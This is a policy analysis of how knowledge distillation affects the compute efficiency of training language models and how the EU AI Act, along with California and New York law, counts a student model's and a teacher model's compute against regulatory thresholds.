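Thinking Machines Lab had claimed that on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers, was 50 to 100 times as compute-efficient as reinforcement learning. Liu, Li and colleagues at Salesforce tested the idea by counting operations for both methods in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026). The students were mostly Qwen3 base models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the outside teachers were finished Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion. For reinforcement learning, the student wrote several answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

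Reinforcement learning generally did better than distillation. On a programming test, a student of 4 billion parameters reached 46.4% after 0.6 × 10^18 operations of reinforcement learning. The same student peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 × 10^18 operations with a teacher of 8 billion parameters, and at 28.7% after 68.7 × 10^18 with a teacher of 32 billion. Reinforcement learning also did better on a selection of maths problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and a teacher had usually solved, although it should struggle on such problems because the student has few correct answers to learn from.

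The result was consistently reversed only when the teacher was the student's own base model after reinforcement learning. On maths, reinforcement learning took 10.1 × 10^18 operations to bring a 4-billion-parameter model to 33.9%. Distilling that improved model back into the original reached the same score with 0.2 × 10^18 operations, about a fiftieth as many. For a single subject, though, this doesn't reduce the developer's total compute, because the developer already has the improved model and distilling it only adds more.

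Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found a clear advantage for distillation in a different setting, where the student was an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on teacher-written text. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours. Distillation also raised the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. A student may therefore learn solutions from a teacher that it would hardly ever find by practising alone.

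These two studies are hard to reconcile. Alibaba measured chip-hours, which depend on how efficiently each method uses the chips, and reported only one comparison, on maths and code questions. Its student had also already been trained by teacher models. That may have helped, but Liu and colleagues also prepared some students with reasoning text, in one case written by the same model that later served as the teacher, and reinforcement learning still did better. An outside teacher won on maths when they had the student write one answer per question instead of eight, but the advantage disappeared on code and on mixtures of subjects. They tested only the standard form of on-policy distillation, and newer variants may do better. Alibaba's factor of ten holds for one model and one training recipe, so a regulator should not treat it as a constant.

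### Companies distilling their own models

Distillation is now a routine step in making commercial models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models for images and text, describes lightweight models that first train on larger models' answers and then receive feedback on their own outputs. Alibaba says that distillation in its language-only Qwen3 series took a tenth of the chip-hours of the four-stage post-training method it used for its flagships.

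More recently, companies have used distillation to combine models as well as to shrink them. They train separate specialists, for example in maths, programming and following instructions, then distil them into one general model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten teachers, along with MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2. Liu and colleagues add Kimi K3. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists through single-token on-policy distillation, with each specialist scoring the student's answers in its own subject.

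Liu and colleagues measured how much compute the procedure saves. Training two specialists, in maths and code, took 10.7 × 10^18 operations, and merging them into one student took another 0.55 × 10^18. The total was 42% lower than reinforcement learning on both subjects at once needed to reach the performance level at which they compared the two methods. With four subjects the saving was 31.6%. These figures include the teachers' reinforcement learning, so distillation can save compute even when all post-training is counted. Apple's finding against training a teacher for one student concerned pre-training, where a single run on all the text works well. Reinforcement learning on several subjects at once seems to work less well, and training on each subject separately avoids the problem.

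For the two-subject model, about 95% of the post-training compute went into the specialists. A count that covered only the final student's run would leave out nearly all of it, even though the same developer trained every model.

### Where the gains stop

A stronger teacher does not reliably make a better student. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on school and competition maths. Each teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning. The smallest student's peak score was 40.8% with a teacher of 3 billion parameters, 39.0% with one of 7 billion and 37.7% with one of 14 billion. Larger students gained from larger teachers, but generally only until the teacher was about their own size.

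The researchers summarised the pattern in a formula for the student's lowest error rate, E_S:

E_S ≈ 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × E_T^(0.95)

Here N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, and E_T is the teacher's error rate. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula sets N_T equal to N_S. If the teacher is smaller and stays the same, doubling the student's size cuts the student's error by about a fifth. Because the exponent on N_T is positive, the smaller of two teachers with the same score is better.

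Students always outperformed teachers smaller than themselves. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 77.7% with the weakest teacher, which had 0.5 billion. A teacher that small adds almost nothing to a compute count, but most of the student's ability comes from its own pre-training, which the count already includes. Bao and colleagues ran each teacher-student pair once, all in one model family and one subject, so the exponents may not hold elsewhere.

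The student's base model also limits the gain. Before R1, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Distillation from R1 worked at 7 billion parameters and even at 1.5 billion, but DeepSeek started those two students from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised in maths. Among the Qwen-based students, AIME scores rose with size, from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% at 32 billion.

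An older worry is that a student learns its teacher's style but little of its capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy, and the researchers concluded that developers of open models would do better to build stronger base models.

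Later work has overturned part of that conclusion. R1's students score far above models without such training on AIME, where a fluent style earns no marks because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. These students had better base models than the students of 2023, and their training text showed the full working as well as the answer. But DeepSeek did not report their results on tests of factual recall, where imitation had failed most clearly, so the 2023 finding may still hold for factual knowledge.

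The gains from distillation can be narrow. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AIME maths test, with 28.9% against 9.3%. It scored lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, with 33.8% against 49.9%, and on a programming test, with 16.9% against 32.9%. The student with 32 billion parameters had more even gains, but it also improved most in maths. It closed 86% of the gap between the ordinary chat version of its base model and R1 on AIME, and 58% on GPQA Diamond.

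Other evidence suggests that reasoning habits do carry over to neighbouring subjects, at least where the base model already knows the facts. *LIMO* reports that its 817 examples also improved results on a range of unfamiliar tests, by 40.5 percentage points over models trained on 100 times as much data. Alibaba distilled its 8-billion-parameter student on maths and code questions only, yet the student's GPQA Diamond score rose from 55.6% to 63.3%.

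Distillation can also fail. When Liu and colleagues used a single outside teacher of 8 billion parameters for four subjects at once, the student's scores fell to zero on most of them, even though this teacher was the strongest model overall. The student's answers grew longer, and it repeated itself without stopping. A developer would notice this at once and try something else, so such failures make distillation less reliable but do less to limit what a determined developer can achieve with it.

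### Dangerous capabilities

The researchers tested the students on maths, programming, science, general knowledge and instruction-following. They did not test whether a student could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, so their results don't directly measure how much dangerous ability a teacher passes on.

DeepSeek's published results include extensive safety tests of R1 but none of the students. Those tests mainly check whether a model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests. They are a poor measure of capability, because a model that refuses every such request may still be capable of serious harm once someone removes its safeguards, and a model that complies may be too weak to cause serious harm.

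Of the tests the students did take, GPQA Diamond comes closest, since it includes doctoral-level biology and chemistry. But answering set exam questions is very different from giving practical help over weeks of laboratory work. Competitive programming is also very different from finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's network.

These results leave open whether distillation also increases dangerous abilities. The increase may be small, because a teacher that refuses to discuss pathogens will produce no training text about them, and students seem to gain less on tasks that need detailed knowledge than on tasks that need long reasoning. But the base model's training data may already include the relevant science, and better reasoning could help the model use that knowledge, much as *LIMO* proposes for mathematics. A direct test would train a copy of a base model on a teacher's outputs,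 remove the safeguards from both the original and the copy, and compare them on biology and cybersecurity tasks.

### Orders of magnitude

The saving depends heavily on whether the count includes the teacher's training. The table covers both the post-training experiments and pruning by Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia. For the merged specialists, the middle column compares the merging stage alone with joint reinforcement learning.

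| Comparison | Saving without the teacher's training | Saving with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned and distilled model of 8 billion parameters, against a similar one trained from scratch | about 40 times | 1.8 times, across a family of three |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation against reinforcement learning | about 10 times, in chip-hours | not reported |
| A model's own reinforcement-learned version as teacher, Liu and colleagues | 50 times | none |
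| Two specialists merged, against joint reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues | over 30 times | 1.7 times |

The successful cases reduce compute by a factor of 10 to 100 if the teacher's training is left out, but by less than a factor of two, or not at all, if it is included. For the merged specialists, the teacher's training means their reinforcement learning. The comparison excludes the compute used to pre-train the base model, which is the same for both methods.

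The first row of the table matters most for a threshold because it concerns pre-training, which uses most of a typical student's compute. The savings in the other rows hardly change a student's total. Alibaba reports a pre-training dataset of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, so pre-training a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Even if each chip had performed 10^15 operations a second, about the peak for an H100, the 1,800 chip-hours of distillation would have added less than 0.4% to this, and the reinforcement learning less than 4%.

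The same holds for larger students. If each of the 800,000 examples from R1 had filled the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, and the student with 32 billion parameters had read them all three times, fine-tuning would have taken about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. Pre-training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.9 × 10^24, more than a hundred times as much. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples from Gemini took at most 2.5 × 10^19, about a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training compute. Including the compute used to generate the text seldom makes much difference either, since even phi-4's extreme share was only about a quarter. A student's ability can therefore rise sharply in post-training while its compute count barely changes.

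The estimate of one to two orders of magnitude has several weaknesses. It rests on a handful of comparisons, some measured in operations and others in chip-hours. The savings in the table come from students of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's comparison with reinforcement learning used models of up to 32 billion, so these experiments do not show whether the ratios hold for much larger students. Many of the tests are in maths, which suits distillation, and a score of 94% on MATH-500 leaves little room to measure further improvement.

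Undistilled models for comparison are also getting harder to find. DeepSeek ran one of its reinforcement-learning experiments on an older model, released before the first reasoning models, to be sure it had never trained on their output. Newer base models may already have done so. If so, experiments that use them as undistilled baselines understate the gain from distillation.

It would be most useful for a regulator to know how much ordinary training could replace a teacher. These experiments don't show that for reasoning models. DeepSeek's undistilled model had reached 47% on AIME when its training ended, compared with 72.6% for the student, and the company did not establish whether more compute would have closed the gap or how much it would have taken.

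## How a distilled model can fall below a threshold

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos treat distillation as one of several kinds of model reuse that could create a legal loophole. They see a potential loophole when the new model is at least as capable as the original and stays below the threshold only because of the reuse. They assume that reuse can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. This figure rests partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, which is only a rough guide to compute savings because a small model can still train on a lot of text.

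In Europe, a developer whose model stays below 10^25 operations generally does not have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents or secure its weights. The table shows who has these duties in four cases, assuming the student stays below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe two of the cases, the small teacher and the unreleased teacher.

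| Teacher | Who has the five duties for the teacher | Who has them for the student | Safeguards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | No one | No one | All five, for both models |
| Above it, never released | Disputed | No one | All five for the student, perhaps for the teacher too |
| Above it, sold by the student's developer | That developer | No one | All five for the student |
| Above it, sold by another company | The other company | No one | All five for the student, sometimes basic documentation too |

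A student below the threshold can still come under these duties, because the threshold only creates a presumption and the Act also covers any model as capable as the most advanced ones. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, Harned gives this as a reason why distilling to avoid the European threshold might fail. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model passes a compute test. The Commission would have to learn about a capable student below the threshold some other way.

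### A teacher below the threshold

Suppose a developer has a model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would take more than 10^25. Instead, the developer could use the existing model as a teacher and train a student with another 6 × 10^24. The two runs total 1.4 × 10^25 operations, but each is below the 10^25 threshold, so the developer has none of the five duties for either model.

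This works only if the student becomes clearly better than its teacher, and distillation alone is poorly suited to that. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite reincarnation, a reinforcement learning method that uses a trained model to speed up the training of its successor. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the successor only had to match the earlier model, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when the successor had to surpass it. Their tenfold figure is therefore probably too high for this case. Even halving the compute would matter to some developers, because a model that would otherwise need almost 2 × 10^25 operations could stay below the European threshold.

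### A teacher that never goes on sale

A developer can also train a teacher above the threshold and keep it inside the company. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model. In the earlier worked example, training the teacher took 12 times the European threshold. If the company sold only the student fine-tuned on the teacher's text, its only product would be at about a quarter of the threshold.

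The Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally, in which case no one would have duties under it for such a teacher. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls the coverage of these models an open question. The Act applies to general-purpose models once a company places them on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research and development before then. But AI companies usually build their internal models into working systems for their staff, and Pistillo argues that putting such a system into service should count as placing the model on the market.

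The Commission's guidelines partly support a broad reading. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. Using a teacher to generate training data for a commercial student arguably fits that description, but the guidelines don't mention this case. A developer could reply that it used the teacher only for development, or it could keep the teacher outside Europe. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "on the Union market" is still unclear.

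California and New York laws cover unreleased teachers more clearly than the EU AI Act does. California requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. In New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, so keeping the teacher off the market does not change the developer's status. But the two states' compute threshold is ten times the European one. If a developer trained an unreleased teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations, neither state's law would treat the teacher as a frontier model, and the European duties would apply only if the EU AI Act covers internal use.

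If no law covers the teacher, the developer doesn't have to tell a regulator that the model exists or protect its weights. The lack of a duty to protect the weights is a serious gap, because a thief can steal a model even if it isn't on sale.

### A regulated teacher with an unregulated student

A company may sell the teacher as its flagship and the student as a cheaper version. It then has all five duties for the teacher and none for the student. It may publish the student's weights, and it doesn't have to report a serious incident involving the student. No one has to check which of the teacher's abilities the student has acquired, or whether the student refuses the same dangerous requests.

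The Commission's guidelines might narrow this gap. They treat a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. Read this way, a company's duties for a teacher could extend to a student it made by pruning that teacher. But the guidelines also say that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, so a student like Gemma 3, which had its own pre-training run, would seem to be a separate model.

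### A teacher that belongs to another company

When the teacher belongs to a company other than the student's developer, that company has duties for the teacher but not for the models that customers train on its outputs, and it may not know those models exist. The student's developer may not have access to the company's full evaluations of the teacher, so it may know little about which dangerous abilities the student could have acquired.

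A developer that starts from an existing open model may not have even the basic European duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Muennighoff and colleagues used about a hundred-thousandth of the original compute when they fine-tuned an Alibaba model on 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini. A company that did the same today would probably not count as a provider. Google would have duties for Gemini and Alibaba for its original model, but nobody would have to document or evaluate the altered model.

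### Avoidance or ordinary practice

Developers have reason to save compute even without regulation. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out, compute costs developers money whether or not it is regulated. The word "loophole" suggests that developers distil models to avoid regulation, but neither Pistillo and Villalobos nor Harned names a developer that has done this.

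Hiding a teacher to avoid a threshold would also be expensive. Training one can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a company that keeps it off the market gives up what it could earn from selling it. A company may also release the student first because the teacher is unfinished, as Meta did with Maverick. A company that already evaluates and secures a flagship model has less to gain from keeping a student unregulated, since it already has the staff and procedures. The incentive is probably stronger for a smaller company with no regulated model, which would otherwise have to hire the staff and develop the procedures from scratch.

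The duties don't depend on the developer's motive. A developer who wants to avoid regulation and one who wants a cheaper product could train the same student in the same way, so a rule aimed only at deliberate avoidance would be hard to enforce. It would also leave out every student made for ordinary commercial reasons.

New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but an amendment signed in March 2026 removed that provision. In New York, at least, leaving out distilled models is better described as a choice about the law's scope than as an accidental loophole.

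### Whether regulating the teacher is enough

One defence of the present rules is that a student rarely exceeds its teacher, so evaluating the teacher already shows the most the student could do. Heim and Koessler take a similar view of fine-tuned versions of a model. They think developers need not repeat evaluations for every minor variation, but recommend repeating them for a new model family.

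This defence is most convincing when the teacher's weights are public. Anyone can then download the stronger model, so the student mainly makes its capability cheaper to use. The defence is less convincing when the teacher is available only as an online service, because the owner can refuse requests and block users who misuse the model. If someone publishes a student's weights, people can use much of the same capability without those controls.

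A student can also be much weaker than its teacher and still be a concern. The teacher in the worked example is so far above the European threshold that even a much weaker student could match a model that needed more than 10^25 operations to train without a teacher. The threshold would cover that model but not the student.

Some students exceed their teachers. A model merged from several specialists may be stronger overall than any of them, and the students that Bao and colleagues tested outperformed smaller teachers. A developer can also continue training a student with reinforcement learning after distillation, and the teacher's evaluation results do not set an upper limit on what the student learns from that training.

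### Where new capabilities appear first

Another defence is that thresholds are meant to catch new capabilities, which usually appear first in the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler give priority to models beyond the current frontier because these may have dangerous abilities that no one has seen before. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep arising where companies use the most compute. If this is right, a regulator that examines the largest models will learn of new dangers early, and most students will only reproduce abilities the regulator already knows about.

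This argument fits the American threshold better than the European one. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so the European threshold covered the leading models of the time. With the largest training runs growing about fourfold a year, the frontier would have been about 16 times higher two years later, and a model just above the European threshold would be far behind it. A threshold that low mainly provides a margin of safety by covering models that could be dangerous even though stronger ones exist, and many distilled models fit that description.

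A model can gain new abilities without a much larger training run. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on the GPQA Diamond science test and o1 scored 77%, although the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That training still needed a strong base model, so the example is consistent with the view that large developers reach new abilities first. But a regulator who looks only for very large runs could miss the stage at which a new ability appears.

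The five duties also have purposes besides discovering new capabilities. Securing weights and reporting incidents remain useful after another company has shown that the capability exists. A regulator learns about a new capability early only if the developer has to disclose it. If the law does not cover unreleased teachers, the defence fails where it matters most, because the new capability first appears in a model that the developer does not have to disclose.

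### Comparison with algorithmic progress

Distillation also resembles the general improvement in training methods that erodes every compute threshold. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this improvement with a simple model. Let i be the money a developer spends on compute, b the number of operations it buys and p the performance of the resulting model:

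b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

The function f_h improves as chips get cheaper, and f_a improves as algorithms get better. A given level of performance therefore costs less over time, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the largest spenders move ahead too (the performance effect). In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches a new capability first, then a company with a moderate budget does, and eventually an individual can afford it.

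If distillation is just another improvement in f_a, it needs no special rule. Lawmakers would have to adjust thresholds for better algorithms anyway and could allow for distillation at the same time.

But the performance of a student depends on its teacher as well as on its own compute. With b_S for the student's compute and p_T for the teacher's performance, one could write

p_S = f(b_S, p_T)

Unlike a better general algorithm, which helps every developer, distillation helps most when a stronger model already exists. It therefore does more for followers than for the leading developer, though the leader can still save compute by merging its own specialist models. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, distillation has a strong access effect and a weaker performance effect, so it narrows the gap between leaders and followers.

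Distillation can also reduce compute much sooner than general progress in algorithms does. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about two and a half years. If the tenfold estimate for distillation holds, a developer with access to a suitable teacher could achieve the same reduction on its next model.

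A lower threshold for everyone would be a poor response to this difference because it would also cover models trained without a teacher, which tend to be less capable for the same compute. Epoch AI thinks that periodic updates to the threshold could deal with better pre-training algorithms, but probably not with methods such as distillation, whose effect on capability is harder to predict. A regulator could at least try to count the teacher's compute, since the teacher is a specific model with its own training records, whereas general improvements in algorithms leave no comparable figure to add.

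Pilz and colleagues describe how a developer that offers its model only as an online service can charge for it and add safeguards against misuse. Distillation also weakens this control, because the developer has no such control over a student that a customer trains on the model's answers. The customer may fall outside the American laws because it has never trained a large enough model, and it may have none of the five European duties.

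Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should use the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its wider spread to prepare defences. Distillation could shorten that time, and the developers who catch up have no duty to notify anyone. The size of this effect is uncertain because the distillation experiments did not test student models for dangerous abilities.

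## What the European Union counts

Whether a student model falls under the five European duties depends first on which operations its developer must count. The AI Act specifies these only in outline, and an annex to the Commission's guidelines gives the details. The annex excludes the teacher's training but counts much of the computation used to run the teacher.

### The Act and its recital

Article 51 of the AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 operations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online edition of the provision,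 still gave that figure on 27 July 2026.

Article 51 doesn't define "cumulative", but a recital explains it. Recitals precede the articles of an EU law and guide its interpretation without creating duties of their own. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the total includes computation used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

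Distillation is not among the examples, but "such as" leaves the list open. If a company trains a teacher only to distil it, training the teacher is arguably an activity intended to enhance the student's capabilities. The argument is weaker if the company trained the teacher to sell it and distilled it later, even though the operations are the same. The wording also favours a narrower reading, because Article 51 refers to computation used for the model's own training, and the recital's example is generating synthetic data, which is a separate step from training the model that generates it.

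### The Commission's counting rules

The European Commission gave its interpretation of the Act in guidelines dated 18 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under their annex, the training compute of a model without systemic risk includes only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and this is the count used for the lower threshold of 10^23. The threshold of 10^25, used for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, applies to the cumulative amount of training compute.

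As a general rule, the wide count covers "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Without the more specific rules that follow, this would seem to include the teacher's training.

If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the forward passes that generated the data, including those for discarded samples. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to select the 10.

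If a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a model from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts too.

The Commission then lists compute that providers need not count:

- compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data
- "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation"
- compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
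- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them
- repeated calculations that save memory during training

The list may change as technology evolves. The Commission explains that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, but it gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training.

Providers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30% of their estimate, and they should document their assumptions. This margin matters near the threshold, because a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 without exceeding the margin.

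### What the rules mean for a student

The guidelines don't work through an example of distillation, so how they apply to a student is a matter of interpretation. The clearest consequence is that the compute used to train the teacher's weights counts toward a student that starts from those weights, but not toward one that starts from random weights. In the earlier cost formula, the weight b on the teacher's training is 1 for the first student and 0 for the second.

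Training the parent of Nvidia's pruned model took about 160 times as much compute as the pruned model's own training run. The Commission doesn't specify whether all of a parent's compute counts toward a student that keeps only some of the parent's weights. Since training adjusts all the weights together, there is no obvious way to assign a share of the compute to the weights that were kept, and counting the full amount is the simplest reading.

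The table applies the rules to the earlier worked example, with a teacher of 400 billion parameters and a student of 30 billion.

| How the developer makes the student | Likely EU count |
|---|---|
| Prunes the teacher and retrains what remains | over 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Starts from random weights, with the teacher scoring all 15 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 if scoring counts, 2.7 × 10^24 if not |
| Starts from random weights, pre-trains on ordinary text and fine-tunes on 10 billion private tokens from the teacher | 2.7 × 10^24 |

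The most important uncertainty is in the middle row. The annex has a rule for a teacher that generates data but none for a teacher that scores existing text, as Gemma 3's teacher did. The annex is probably best read as counting the scoring, because scoring contributes to the student's capabilities and so falls under the general rule, while the exclusion for distillation covers only the parent's training. The scores are also training data that a model generated. A provider could reply that synthetic data ordinarily means text or images, but it would still have to explain why the general rule doesn't apply.

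Counting the teacher's scoring of training tokens could put Gemma 3 27B above the threshold. The student's own training took 2.3 × 10^24 operations. If the teacher scored each token once and had more than about 275 billion active parameters, adding its scoring would bring the total above 10^25.

Codistillation makes the count harder still, because Llama 4 Maverick shared forward passes with its teacher's pre-training. Meta need not count these passes, since they helped train a parent model, but under the general rule it should count them, since they also contributed to Maverick's capabilities. On the earlier illustrative figures, Maverick is above the threshold if all the passes count and well below it if none do.

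Which compute counts also depends on how a developer combines specialist models. If the developer averages their weights, the compute used to train every specialist counts. But if the developer distils them into one general model, the specialists become parent models, and the compute used to train them apparently need not count. Training the specialists took nearly all of the post-training compute in the two-subject experiment by Liu and colleagues.

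A developer could not fully rely on this exclusion, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model, and compute that updates a model's parameters should always count. However, the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which seems to cover specialist models made from the same base model.

If a developer publishes a synthetic dataset, the compute used to generate it is not counted. The Commission's reason for this exclusion makes sense for a developer who downloads data of unknown origin, but it is less convincing for one who generates the data, knows how much compute that took and then publishes it. The exclusion covers both, and the Commission does not specify when the data must become public or how long it must stay public.

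The effect is negligible for a fine-tuning set like the one in the worked example. It is larger for a trillion tokens of generated pre-training text, but publishing that text would also give it to competitors, so few companies are likely to do this just to lower their compute count.

Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count toward the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, even if the data is private. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 30 billion. Writing the tokens takes 6 × 10^23 operations, but only the 6 × 10^22 operations used to train the student update its parameters, so the student stays below the threshold. The Commission could still treat the student as a general-purpose model if it performs a wide range of tasks competently, but the Commission expects such exceptions to be rare.

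### The draft and the final text

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, consulted on a draft in April 2025. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* counted activities that form part of a model's training or feed directly into it, such as synthetic data generation. It left out work done before the large pre-training run, such as research and small test runs.

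The draft didn't mention distillation or the training of a teacher, so it provides no evidence that the Commission first counted the teacher's compute and later dropped it. Its general wording could support counting that compute, because training a teacher arguably feeds into the student's training, or excluding it, because the teacher may be trained before the student's pre-training run.

The Commission's final text excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data, an exclusion the draft lacked. Under the draft, providers that obtained a synthetic dataset from someone else, or generated it with another company's model, could use reasonable estimates when they couldn't calculate the compute exactly. The final text omits that passage. A company that privately collects answers from another company's model should still count the forward passes, but it may not know the teacher's size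 and can rely only on the general 30% margin.

The final text is more lenient than the draft on two other points. The draft accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, and it set the lower threshold at 10^22 instead of 10^23. The 1-billion-parameter student in the example above would have exceeded the draft's threshold.

Some accounts, including a summary by the law firm DLA Piper and a later version of a paper on compute accounting by Casper and colleagues, report that the Commission counts the teacher's training. Under the final text, it does so only where the student reuses the teacher's weights. A reader could easily make this mistake by stopping at the general rule, before the list of exclusions.

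### Companies that modify another company's model

Many student models start from an open model that another company trained. Under the Commission's indicative test, the student's developer counts as a provider only if training the student uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

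If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The fixed threshold can be much stricter than the relative one. For example, training a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.9 × 10^24 operations. A modifier who knows this can use up to 6.4 × 10^23 operations before becoming a provider, about 19 times as much as one who must use the fixed threshold.

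The Commission chose a relative test because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so modifiers of large models would cross a fixed limit with less data. This reasoning covers how much data a modifier uses but not where the data came from. DeepSeek used less compute than even the fixed limit when it fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter student on R1's examples, yet the student scored far higher on AIME than the ordinary chat version of the same base model.

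In the draft, the AI Office assumed that no modifications at the time significantly changed systemic risk, and it described the one-third test as forward-looking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high limit as a way to spare most developers who fine-tune models. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a modifier as a provider if a little compute produced a large gain in ability. But it would first have to notice the gain, and the modifier could cite the published test in its defence.

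When the original model has no systemic risk, only the compute used for parameter updates counts toward the one-third threshold, so the modifier can leave out the compute used to generate the teacher's text. When the original model has systemic risk, the compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts, but the compute used to train the teacher does not.

The duties of a modifier that passes the test also depend on the original model. If that model is ordinary, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notification.

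The final text also leaves a gap that the draft would have closed. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is less than a third of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the indicative test. The first company's model never reached the threshold. The draft would have added the two figures and placed the systemic-risk duties on the second company if it knew or should have known the original's compute. The gap can arise for any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25.

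### Designation below the threshold

The Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission explains in its FAQ that this covers models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold. Recital 113, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the power to models that the Commission previously didn't know about.

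The criteria in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute, which the Commission may also infer from cost, time or energy use. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Even if a distilled model looks harmless by its size and compute, the Commission could treat text from a strong teacher as high-quality data, and a small, cheap model may reach many users.

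The Commission interprets "the most advanced models" as a standard that rises over time, so a student that matches the leading models of two years ago would probably not be designated for its capabilities. It might still be more capable than a model trained without a teacher using just over 10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk.

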